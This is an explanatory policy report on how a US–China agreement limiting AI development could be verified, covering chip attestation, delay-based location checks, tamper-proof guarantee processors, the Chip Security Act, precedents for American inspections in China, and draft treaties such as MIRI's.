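An attestation is a cryptographically signed statement that a chip produces about its identity, software or work. The signature depends on two keys, which are long, mathematically linked numbers. The private key stays inside the chip from the time it is made, and the manufacturer publishes the public key. Only the private key can produce the chip's signature, which anyone with the public key can check.

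To identify a chip, an inspector sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with its private key and returns it. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't replay an old answer. A serial number printed on a label can be copied. IAPS reports that in a 2026 smuggling case involving the server maker Super Micro, the defendants allegedly put copied labels on non-working replicas to fool inspectors. A replica without the chip's private key could not have signed the number.

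The signature shows which chip sent a report, but the chip might be running software that falsifies it. Secure boot addresses this by checking the software at start-up. A small program that nobody can alter examines the next layer of software and runs it only if it carries an approved signature. That layer then checks the one above it. The chip can include a hash of the software in its signed report, so the inspector knows which version is running. The chip's vendor usually decides which software to approve, though Baker and colleagues think an agreement might give that power to the inspecting side.

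Once approved software controls the chip, it can also record the chip's work. The software would hash the program, the data and the finished model, and the chip would sign the hashes to produce a certificate. This certificate could show that a particular model came from particular code and data, without revealing either. If the software numbered its certificates, a gap in the sequence would show that the owner had withheld one. Developers have already released a limited version. A complete version is harder to build because the software would have to recognise a model that the owner had disguised in the chip's memory.

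All of this fails if someone extracts the private key or gets around the start-up check, and hardware security has a mixed record. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in this kind of security technology, across its own products and AMD's. A foreign intelligence service would have more money than the student and could keep the chip as long as it liked. Software updates can fix some flaws, but not those in the circuits.

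### Measuring distance by delay

A chip with a secure key can also help to show where it is. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which gives a limit on the distance:

greatest distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run straight and the chip needs time to sign the reply.

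Suppose an American company exports a chip to Singapore, and a landmark there receives its reply in 2 milliseconds. If the signal travels by fibre, the chip must be within 200 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A quick reply is good evidence that the chip is near, because the owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. A slow reply is not good evidence that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a careful inspector would use that speed to calculate the distance if the state being checked could build a special link.

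*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that using several landmarks can narrow down a chip's possible location. It notes that chips near the border of a country under export controls need particularly accurate measurements. For example, the area within 200 kilometres of Hanoi includes part of southern China.

Delay checks are better at showing which country a chip is in than which building. Placing a chip within 10 kilometres would require a reply within a tenth of a millisecond, and signing the reply could take longer than that. Confirming a Chinese declaration that 100,000 chips are at a particular site near Beijing would therefore require other evidence, such as a visit. The check also stops working when the chip is switched off. IAPS rates the method as highly effective and not invasive, but notes that it shows little while chips are in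 transit or in a warehouse.

If a smuggler extracted the key from a chip in Shenzhen, a cheap computer in Singapore could respond in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart consider this the method's main security problem.

### A second processor in a sealed case

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding dedicated equipment to AI chips instead of relying on the security that chip companies build in. Each AI chip, or group of chips, would sit in a tamper-proof case with a "guarantee processor", a general-purpose processor whose design is published. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt the data, sign statements about it and combine its records with those of other guarantee processors. Thousands of these processors could then support a single statement, for example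 that a training run stayed below an agreed number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number.

If sensors in the case detected an attempt to open it, they would erase the private key, so the chip could no longer sign anything. The case could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it.

In the simplest version, the guarantee processor only produces certificates. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the owner could choose whether to show these certificates to anyone. A stricter version would enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run that exceeds a limit. It might also need new software every three months to keep working. The parties could agree that several governments must sign any change to the rules.

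The equipment could support a limit on training compute, mandatory safety tests during training, or a requirement that several states approve any very large run. It could also keep a model on approved chips. A country without the strongest models could then use a foreign one privately, and the developer would know that nobody could copy the model or remove its safeguards.

Petrie and colleagues use a simple model to ask when two states would keep such an agreement. They find that it could be stable if quick detection held a cheater's chance of winning the AI race to 75 per cent or less. Both states would also have to see at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race, and not value victory at much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. A stripped-down calculation shows why. If keeping the agreement is worth 1 and both defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing,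 breaking it is worth:

0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

Breaking the agreement would be worth about as much as keeping it. If slow detection raised the chance of winning to 90 per cent, breaking it would be worth about 1.2, and a government would gain by cheating. Deterring a government that considered catastrophe very unlikely, as some do, would require faster detection.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) acknowledges that equipping only selected data centers with flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) has an "obvious limitation", because it "cannot speak to activities in non-flexHEG data centers". A state could obey every rule in its equipped data centers and train a forbidden model elsewhere. To close this gap, governments would have to equip nearly all new AI chips, monitor chip factories and keep a register of older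 chips.

A certificate, like a true training record, can't show the purpose of the work, but the equipment might recognise and block some kinds of dangerous biological data. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that a sensitive biology laboratory could use the equipment to prove that it was analysing its data by ordinary methods and not training a powerful model. The proof would also require measures to keep the data from leaving the building.

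### The Chip Security Act and the current export rules

American politicians want to track chips for a narrower reason, to stop smugglers from taking them to China. Eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

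The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but it had a good chance of passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose consent the sponsors needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act would tell the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House committee passed in March, which would accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories" instead of a signal from the chip. That version would give the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that an owner could move chips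 before a predictable visit. Her objection is sound, although the department could make the visits unannounced.

The industry has given different answers on whether chips can be tracked by signal. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

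Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to Eastland, the software can track the location of processors for audits by the American government. This shows that some form of tracking is possible, but not that it would work against an owner with the skill to tamper with the chip.

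Under current export rules, the Commerce Department decides case by case whether Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to Chinese customers. The H200, one generation behind the Blackwell chips, is the most advanced chip Nvidia may sell in China. Nvidia has said it no longer sells H200s there, even under licence, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. A Commerce Department rule from November is a first step towards stopping Chinese companies from using large clusters of chips remotely. The AI Overwatch Act, part of a defence package, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

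The Chip Security Act would give the US government more information about chips abroad, but it would not give the Chinese government any information about chips in American data centres. It would help towards a mutual agreement mainly by testing the technology. It could also make such an agreement harder to reach, because Chinese officials would first encounter chip tracking as a tool of American export controls.

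### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors (hidden ways to access or control a device) in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20, a less powerful chip, to meet American limits on sales to China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and demanded an explanation with supporting documents. It did not publish evidence of a backdoor.

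Nvidia denied the allegation, saying its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. It also argued that governments should not require kill switches, because hackers could find and use them too.

Nvidia could not easily prove its denial, because an AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors and a tester who finds nothing wrong may have missed something. The regulator's suspicion was equally hard to confirm, and China had other reasons to discourage purchases of American chips, including wanting to build up its own industry. The Fleet Intelligence announcement sixteen months later gives Chinese officials an example of an American company collecting chip locations for its government. It doesn't show that the H20 had a backdoor, because Nvidia disclosed the software and it can serve a different purpose.

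American groups also disagree about the risk. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, says signal-based location checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the checks would make the chips less secure. Measuring the signal's delay reveals, by itself, only an approximate distance. The Chinese owner of an American chip would worry more about the software that answers the signal, because a later update could add other functions.

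### Why neither side would believe the other's chips

If the two countries agreed to limit training runs, the United States might give China signed certificates from the Nvidia chips in an American data centre. Nvidia designs the chips, approves their software and is subject to American law. The US government could secretly order it to supply copies of the private keys, or software that left one training run out of the record. The signatures would still be valid, so Chinese inspectors could check every one without discovering the deception.

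American inspectors would have the same problem with Huawei chips in a Chinese data centre. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have built or announced their own versions of Confidential Computing. But a Chinese certificate depends on a Chinese designer, and perhaps on a Chinese factory that no American has inspected.

Washington could be more confident in the design of an American chip used in China than in what happened to it after delivery, because Chinese engineers could take as long as they needed to open it and look for the key. Beijing would worry about what other data the chip sent to the United States and whether Washington could switch it off. American chips may also become rarer in China if American companies sell fewer advanced chips there and Chinese companies make more of their own.

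Publishing the design would ease some of these doubts, because experts from both countries could examine it and ask for the reason behind each choice. Aarne and Petrie warn that the experts might still miss a subtle weakness, and recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They therefore suggest that the two sides might design the most sensitive parts together. This applies particularly to the case, because mathematical proofs of correctness work better for software than for physical defences.

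Inspectors would then have to confirm that the factory had followed the design. Aarne and Petrie propose resident observers, cameras and detailed imaging of a random sample, perhaps one device in a thousand. If a cheater had altered 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample included at least one would be:

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 per cent

If 10,000 devices had been altered, enough for a sizeable secret cluster, the chance that the sample included at least one of them would be over 99.9 per cent. But a thief might need only one altered device to copy a model out of the protected system, and the sample would almost certainly miss it.

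For the United States and China, add-on devices look more practical than jointly inspected AI chips. A guarantee processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, and neither country would have to reveal its best chip designs. Both sides could vet the devices as they would network taps, which would reduce the danger from hidden functions in the devices. The AI chip could still contain a backdoor, but a device that controlled all of the chip's connections could make the backdoor harder to use.

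If the two governments couldn't trust a common device, each could supply its own. In one of Aarne and Petrie's designs, all data passes through two processors, one from each side, and the machine locks if their results differ. Each side could also build its own case, with one case inside the other. Aarne and Petrie think the security equipment might then add 10 per cent to the cost of a chip instead of 5 per cent. This design suits rivals because neither has to trust the other's processor. However, if one side could make its own processor give wrong results on command, it could shut down the other's data centres. Recording the disagreement for inspectors to investigate would be safer than locking the machine.

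Baker and colleagues have a similar answer to the fear of kill switches. Chips could need a regularly renewed licence to keep running, but the country that owned them would issue it, using a few of its own chips. Inspectors could see the licences being issued but could not refuse them. The country would keep control of its data centres, and a secret cluster would stop working unless somebody issued it a licence that the inspectors could see.

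### How long replacement would take

Location checks could come first. IAPS lists them among the methods that the United States could introduce in about a year, because they use attestation functions that chips already have. Trustworthy records of what a chip computed would take longer. Petrie and colleagues expect that high physical security and good verification software will take several years of work.

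If work on a new chip design started now, both governments accepted it after three years, and owners then replaced old chips at the end of a six-year working life, the last old chips would go out of use around the end of 2035. Replacing them sooner would be very expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, assuming $30,000 for each. At that price per unit of computing power, replacing the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 would cost about $600 billion.

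Adding devices to existing chips would be quicker. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use. Four million chips in servers of eight would need half a million sealed cases. If workers installed 1,000 a day, installation would take another 500 working days, or about two years. So equipping even some of the existing chips might take four years, assuming the first design survived attempts to break it.

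New chips would provide most of the world's computing power well before the old ones disappeared. If total computing power doubled every year and every new chip had equipment to report its location and use, chips without it would provide only an eighth of the total after three years. But just 0.5% of the chips sold through 2025 could still complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of the old chips, with some recalled to add the equipment and the rest inspected. They accept that a government could still make its companies falsify the census.

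## American inspectors in China: company audits and export checks

Most of the methods above would eventually put American officials inside Chinese buildings and Chinese officials inside American ones, because someone has to count the chips, install the network taps and open the sealed cases. China has some experience of giving American officials access, though not for checking claims about AI. American export officers have visited Chinese companies for more than twenty years, with interruptions, and American regulators have read the files of Chinese auditors since 2022.

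### Auditors' files and state secrets

A company that sells shares in New York must publish accounts that an auditor has checked. The auditor keeps working papers, a file of the bank letters, contracts and calculations behind its opinion. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron fraud, to inspect auditors. Its inspectors read the working papers and question the people who wrote them, but do not repeat the audit.

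By 2022 more than 50 jurisdictions allowed American inspectors to examine company audits. The SEC, which regulates American stock markets, named only two that did not, mainland China and Hong Kong. Chinese authorities cited state secrets laws, among other grounds, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2022). They also insisted on reviewing audit papers before the Americans saw them, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB issues report on China Hong Kong determinations*. They had some reason to, since the auditor of a state oil company may hold documents that a foreign government would like to read. But inspectors can't tell what has been removed if they see only the papers that the host government has cleared.

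In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that its staff had invented about $300 million of sales. That December Donald Trump signed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, under which the PCAOB decides whether a foreign government is preventing complete inspections. If it finds obstruction three years in a row, the SEC must ban trading in the shares of companies that used auditors from that place. The count began in 2021, so the first bans could have come in 2024. About 200 Chinese companies were at risk, according to *Chinese firms avert delisting as U.S. audit watchdog gets full inspection access* (Prentice, Xie and Heavey, 2022).

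The Chinese government's refusal would have hurt Chinese companies and their shareholders, many of whom were American, but the act imposed no penalty on the government itself.

The PCAOB made its first finding of obstruction in 2021. On 26 August 2022 it signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. According to the PCAOB's summary, its inspectors alone would choose which audit firms and audits to examine. They could see complete working papers and keep what they needed, and they could interview anyone who had worked on the audits.

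### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

From September to November 2022, more than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong, inspecting KPMG Huazhen, from mainland China, and the Hong Kong firm of PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). According to the PCAOB, they chose from the types of audit that China had previously kept from them, including those of large state-owned companies. The firms learned of their selection only after the protocol was signed. The inspectors began with five audits and added three more, one of them because a firm disclosed something new on the first day. The Chinese authorities delivered two large batches of documents on time, and the PCAOB reported that nobody had withheld or blacked out anything.

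China's securities regulator described the arrangement differently, saying that the Americans would obtain the papers through Chinese authorities and that Chinese officials would take part in interviews. Both descriptions can be accurate, but an accountant may speak less freely with an official of his own government in the room. Working papers refer to one another, so the inspectors could probably tell if any were missing.

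On 15 December the PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction, which restarted the three-year count. Later that month, Congress shortened the count to two years. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, pointed out that the PCAOB's decision concerned access and not the quality of the audits.

In May 2023 the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits it had inspected and three of the four at PwC, meaning that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. About 40 per cent of all the audits the PCAOB inspected that year, across all countries, had such deficiencies. The eight audits were chosen partly for their risk, so they can't represent all audits in China, and a weak audit doesn't mean that the company's accounts were false. Still, the bad results are some evidence that the inspectors saw real files, since anyone preparing files for show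 would have made them look better.

Some records remained unavailable to inspectors for other reasons. Two weeks before the protocol, five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The PCAOB could still examine audits from their years on the exchange, but it would have no right to examine later ones. Since March 2023, Chinese rules have also required companies to get official approval before they give an auditor documents containing state secrets. Audit files may therefore contain less information than before, even when inspectors can see them in full.

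The arrangement has survived so far. In February 2025 Trump ordered his administration to determine whether companies covered by the act were meeting adequate auditing standards. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched his inspectors work in Shanghai and met the head of the securities regulator. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) links the trip to Washington's growing scrutiny of the agreement. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side repeated that it would not lower its standards for inspections in China, and calls continued full access the key to cooperation.

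### Checking what became of American goods

The US Commerce Department, which licenses exports of many dual-use goods, has a narrower interest in Chinese sites. It wants to know whether buyers are using the goods as promised. Its Bureau of Industry and Security sends officers from American embassies to do end-use checks. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* distinguishes a pre-license check, in which officers examine the buyer before anything is shipped, from a post-shipment verification, in which they look for the goods afterwards.

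In China the commerce ministry must approve and schedule each visit. The two governments were arguing about these checks long before AI chips became a concern. In October 2003 Kenneth Juster, the American official in charge, warned that without progress on checks the United States would be less able to license exports to some Chinese companies (USINFO 2003). The ministry agreed to new procedures the following April. In October 2004 Juster said that the visits were meeting no resistance and had found no diverted goods (USINFO 2004). The ministry knew in advance where the officers were going, which weakens this as evidence that goods were not being diverted. The Commerce Department's inspector general later concluded that the checks in China and Hong Kong needed improvement, according to a Department of Defense summary.

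When officers can't complete a check, the Bureau of Industry and Security may put the buyer on its Unverified List. The Bureau's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) gives several possible reasons: the company may not be at its stated address, it may be unable to produce the goods, or the host government may not have answered the request. A listing is not a finding of wrongdoing, but American suppliers can no longer use licence exceptions for that buyer. The buyer must also sign a statement before they can send it goods that need no licence. The Entity List is harsher because it requires licences that the Commerce Department often refuses.

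### WuXi Biologics

On 8 February 2022 the Bureau added 33 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List. Two were WuXi Biologics units in Wuxi and Shanghai, which made ingredients for AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. The company had imported controllers for bioreactors, the tanks in which manufacturers grow living cells, and hollow fibre filters, which separate the product from the liquid around it. According to BioPharma-Reporter's *US adds WuXi Biologics subsidiaries to ‘unverified list’ of exporters* (2022), the company said the Commerce Department had approved these imports for ten years. The United States controls exports of this equipment because a weapons plant could also use it.

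The company's shares fell by more than 25 per cent that day, a loss of $9.9 billion. Its chief executive told investors that the pandemic had kept American officers from travelling to China for two years (Brunnstrom and Chiacu, 2022). *Exclusive-Wuxi Biologics takes step to getting off U.S. 'unverified' trade list* (Freifeld, 2022) reports that an American official later agreed that COVID rules explained most of the delay, but said that the Chinese ministry had passed up some opportunities. It also reports that an officer visited the company in the last week of June.

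The Bureau removed the Wuxi unit from the list on 7 October. According to WuXi Biologics (2022), the Bureau removed the Shanghai unit on 16 December, after a separate visit. The Wuxi unit had waited almost five months for the check, then more than three months for the result.

The officer could confirm that the controllers and filters were at the right address, matched the shipping records, and stood in a plant equipped to make medicines. A visit like this can't show how the company used them during the two years without checks, or what it would do with them after the officer left. It also covers only American equipment. If another building had contained European or Chinese bioreactors, the officer would have had no right to ask about them. UNSCOM had far greater powers at Iraq's Al Hakam plant and still couldn't establish the plant's purpose by inspecting the building.

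The checks also did not end American suspicion of the company. In February 2024, members of Congress asked the government to consider sanctions on WuXi Biologics and its sister company WuXi AppTec. In their letter, published by the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2024), they cited the companies' ties to the Chinese Communist Party, which an inspection of filters cannot confirm or rule out.

### Sixty days, then sixty more

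The Bureau of Industry and Security changed its policy on the day it cleared the Wuxi unit. If a host government prevented a check for 60 days, the Bureau would put the company on the Unverified List, and after another 60 days without a check it would begin moving the company to the Entity List. A Chinese company could now lose its American suppliers because its own government had not allowed a check. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* explains that the second period started at once for companies already on the Unverified List. The Bureau also added 31 Chinese organisations to that list the same day, including the Wuhan Institute of Biological Products, a vaccine maker.

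Within two months Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, was describing a "change in attitude" at the Chinese ministry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). The Bureau then removed 25 Chinese companies from the list, effective 16 December. China kept strict COVID controls until early that month, so lifting them can't explain much of the improvement. Effective the same day, the Bureau moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Moscow had kept blocking checks. Russia was already under heavy sanctions over Ukraine and had much less American trade left to protect.

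### The nuclear laboratories

From about 1994, scientists from the American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, also held exchanges with Chinese institutes, including the academy that designs China's warheads. The two sides discussed how to verify arms control agreements and how to guard and account for nuclear material. In July 1998 they demonstrated equipment for guarding and accounting for the material at an institute in Beijing. Each side decided what to show in these exchanges, which were not inspections.

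The exchanges ended in 1999. In May, a committee of the US House of Representatives led by Christopher Cox publicly accused China of stealing design information on American warheads, which China denied. Los Alamos had already fired one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors later charged him with mishandling secret files but never proved that he was a spy. In this case, it was mainly the Americans who feared that contact would leak secrets. Relations worsened further when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, also in May, which Washington said was a mistake.

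### What refusal would have cost

| | Company audits | End-use checks | Laboratory exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted access | The United States | The United States | Both |
| Cost of refusing | About 200 companies could lose their American listings | Buyers could lose American suppliers | The loss of the exchanges |
| Who chose the place and time | The PCAOB chose the audits, on an agreed timetable | The United States chose the company and China's ministry set the date | Both, by agreement |
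| What stayed closed | Records outside the auditor's file | Other equipment and other buildings | Weapons design |

Beijing resisted the PCAOB for over a decade, then allowed its inspections within two years of a law that threatened companies Beijing cared about. Under a similar threat, it sped up end-use checks in about two months. These cases are evidence against the view that China never admits foreign inspectors, but two cases can't prove a general rule, and in both the records and equipment belonged mostly to businesses.

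An AI agreement could use the same kind of pressure for some sites. Since January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has decided case by case whether to license certain advanced chips for China. The bureau could make every licence depend on regular visits to count the chips, which would be an ordinary end-use check on a larger scale. Officers would have to verify each chip's cryptographic identity, since the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly used replicas to fool inspectors. However, Nvidia says it no longer sells H200s in China, and threatening to withhold chips gives little leverage over a buyer who isn't getting them anyway, and none over a data centre full of Huawei chips.

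The PCAOB's inspections suggest a way to check training records. The PCAOB picked a few audits, demanded the whole file for each, and read it in Hong Kong instead of at the company. Inspectors could similarly pick segments of a training run and have the owner bring the checkpoints to a trusted cluster in an agreed place. Unlike the PCAOB, they could not keep copies, because the copies would include the model. This method also would not help with military sites, which neither American programme ever gained access to.

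In both programmes, too, only the Americans inspect. Chinese companies accepted this to get American capital or goods, but in an agreement between equals, Chinese inspectors would expect to enter American data centres. The closest American precedents are discouraging. Pfizer admitted a Russian team only after the vice-president intervened, and Congress turned against the laboratory exchanges over espionage. Beijing also has no equivalent of the New York Stock Exchange that it could close to American companies if Washington refused inspections.

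Even the faster timetable of October 2022 would be too slow for AI, because a government can stall for 120 days before its companies risk being added to the Entity List. In that time, a site with 100,000 H100s could complete four consecutive training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

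## Draft agreements to limit AI development, and how they would be policed

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has published a plan to limit AI development under inspection, so the detailed proposals come from researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a complete draft treaty from November 2025. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), compared several kinds of agreement and examined which ones states could verify. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 how soon each method of checking could be ready. Scher worked on all three, so where they agree, they do not independently confirm each other.

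| | MIRI draft treaty | Harack and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that would make AI more capable | Whatever the parties choose; the main case is rules for data centres | As an example, training runs above an agreed size |
| Who inspects | American and Chinese inspectors, with a joint technical body | The parties, perhaps through an international body | International inspectors |
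| Access needed | Inspectors at data centres, who can read code and training data | Special hardware in data centres, and a shared data centre that protects secrets | Visits, chip counts and cameras now; less access once secure chips exist |
| When it could start | Chip registers within 120 days of taking effect | A few years after serious work begins | Visits almost at once; secure chips after at least two years |

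### A limit below today's models

The MIRI draft would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and his colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit training compute instead. Training runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and anything larger would be illegal. For models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, the ban on further training would start at 10²³ FLOP.

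The upper limit is one-hundredth of the threshold in California's law. By the drafters' count, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit by mid-2025. The treaty would stop progress but let people keep using those models, including existing chatbots.

Before a run that needs approval, the owner would have to show inspectors all the code and training data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. They would also check that the run used only training techniques on an approved list.

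The treaty would also require every chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Governments would update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, which would prevent owners from reporting working chips as broken and using them elsewhere.

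The deadline looks unrealistic even by the timeline in the draft's own appendix, where the largest clusters are registered on the first day but those of 16 H100-equivalents only in the second year. By the appendix's estimate, smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The owners of those chips would have good reason not to report them, so even an honest Chinese government could submit a register with large gaps.

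To stop more efficient training from undermining these limits, the draft agreement would also ban or control research on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations.

The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, whom two large governments could keep track of. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the drafters concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new approach unnoticed. Governments have controlled research before. For example, an American law of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default. But nuclear physicists needed uranium or plutonium to build a weapon, which governments could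 guard, whereas an AI researcher may need only computers that are already on sale.

### A biological model on 16 chips

A cluster of 16 H100s would not have to appear on any register. At 40 per cent use, it could reach 10²³ FLOP, the former American reporting threshold for biological models, in:

10²³ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about six months

The drafters assume faster, less precise arithmetic and 50 per cent use, which would cut the time to about 73 days.

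The institute would still need approval, because that rule depends on the size of the run, not the cluster, but it could start the run without telling anyone. Its 16 chips would fit into two servers. To find a cluster that small, the draft's appendix relies mainly on sales records, monitoring of the black market and whistleblowers, and does not count satellite images or electricity records as useful. A handful of people can run two servers, so there may be no whistleblower.

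If the institute did apply, the inspectors might see coronavirus sequences in its data, but no article of the treaty mentions biological models, and the research limits exempt drug discovery. The treaty's technical body could pause a run that showed worrying abilities, and either country's inspector could refuse approval. But without a rule about biological data, each refusal would depend on the inspector's opinion of the project, and the institute's government could reasonably suspect a political motive.

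The compute limits would also affect biological models unevenly. Training a model with as much compute as xTrimoPGLM would require approval. Using as much as the largest Evo 2, 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be illegal unless the technical body granted an exemption, which it could do for medical technology. But anyone could download Evo 2 and, without approval, train it further with just under 10²² FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about 18 days. Governments that wanted to stop AI work useful for biological weapons would need separate rules, probably about data.

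### A veto for the accused

A state that suspected another of hiding a site could request a challenge inspection. If the treaty's Executive Council approved, the suspected state would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year. But the Council would decide by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. The text does not exclude the suspected state from the decision, so each could block an inspection of its own territory.

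The drafters say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Under the MIRI draft, either government could veto an inspection. It could also veto the technical body's decisions, including an order to switch off chips whose use inspectors could not verify. The draft treaty would therefore be strict about declared training, which needs both countries' approval, but much weaker about suspected sites. A government that refused an inspection would look suspicious, but Coe and Vaynman's work suggests the refusal would prove little.

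Timing is another difficulty, because a state asked about its compliance would have five days to answer. In that time, a site with 100,000 H100s could complete 17 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. A site with 1,000 H100s, too few for satellites to find, would take 29 days to complete one such run.

A single run at the limit might not matter much, because it would only produce another model smaller than many already in use. A cheater using the same methods would need almost eight years with 1,000 H100s, or 290 days with 10,000, to match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The low limit therefore gives inspectors time to discover a violation before it becomes significant in Nitze's sense. This margin would shrink if secret research continued. If efficiency tripled each year, as the drafters assume, a hundredfold margin would last just over four years.

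Under the draft, states could respond to a serious violation with what it calls "Protective Actions". A state with credible evidence that another was developing superintelligence would normally try sanctions or the UN Security Council first. As a last resort, it could sabotage, seize or bomb the violator's chips, and the other parties would agree not to treat this as aggression. The agreement's own Council would review each action, but again by consensus.

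The drafters cite as precedents the cyberattack that damaged Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Unlike Iran, the United States and China have nuclear weapons, and neither would be likely to accept the bombing of its data centres just because it had signed a treaty allowing it. The evidence of a violation might also be wrong, as the evidence behind the al-Shifa strike may have been. The drafters reply that governments would consider such attacks anyway if they feared superintelligence, and that written rules would at least limit them. That is plausible when the target is a small country outside the treaty, but if the United States or China were proven to have violated it, the treaty would more likely end.

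### Five years of serious effort

Harack and colleagues looked for verification methods that would work for many possible treaties, rather than drafting one themselves. They deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that developers could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms would quickly increase what a given amount of compute could do. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover it.

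Even so, they found that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. They rated six examples:

| Example | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
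| Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

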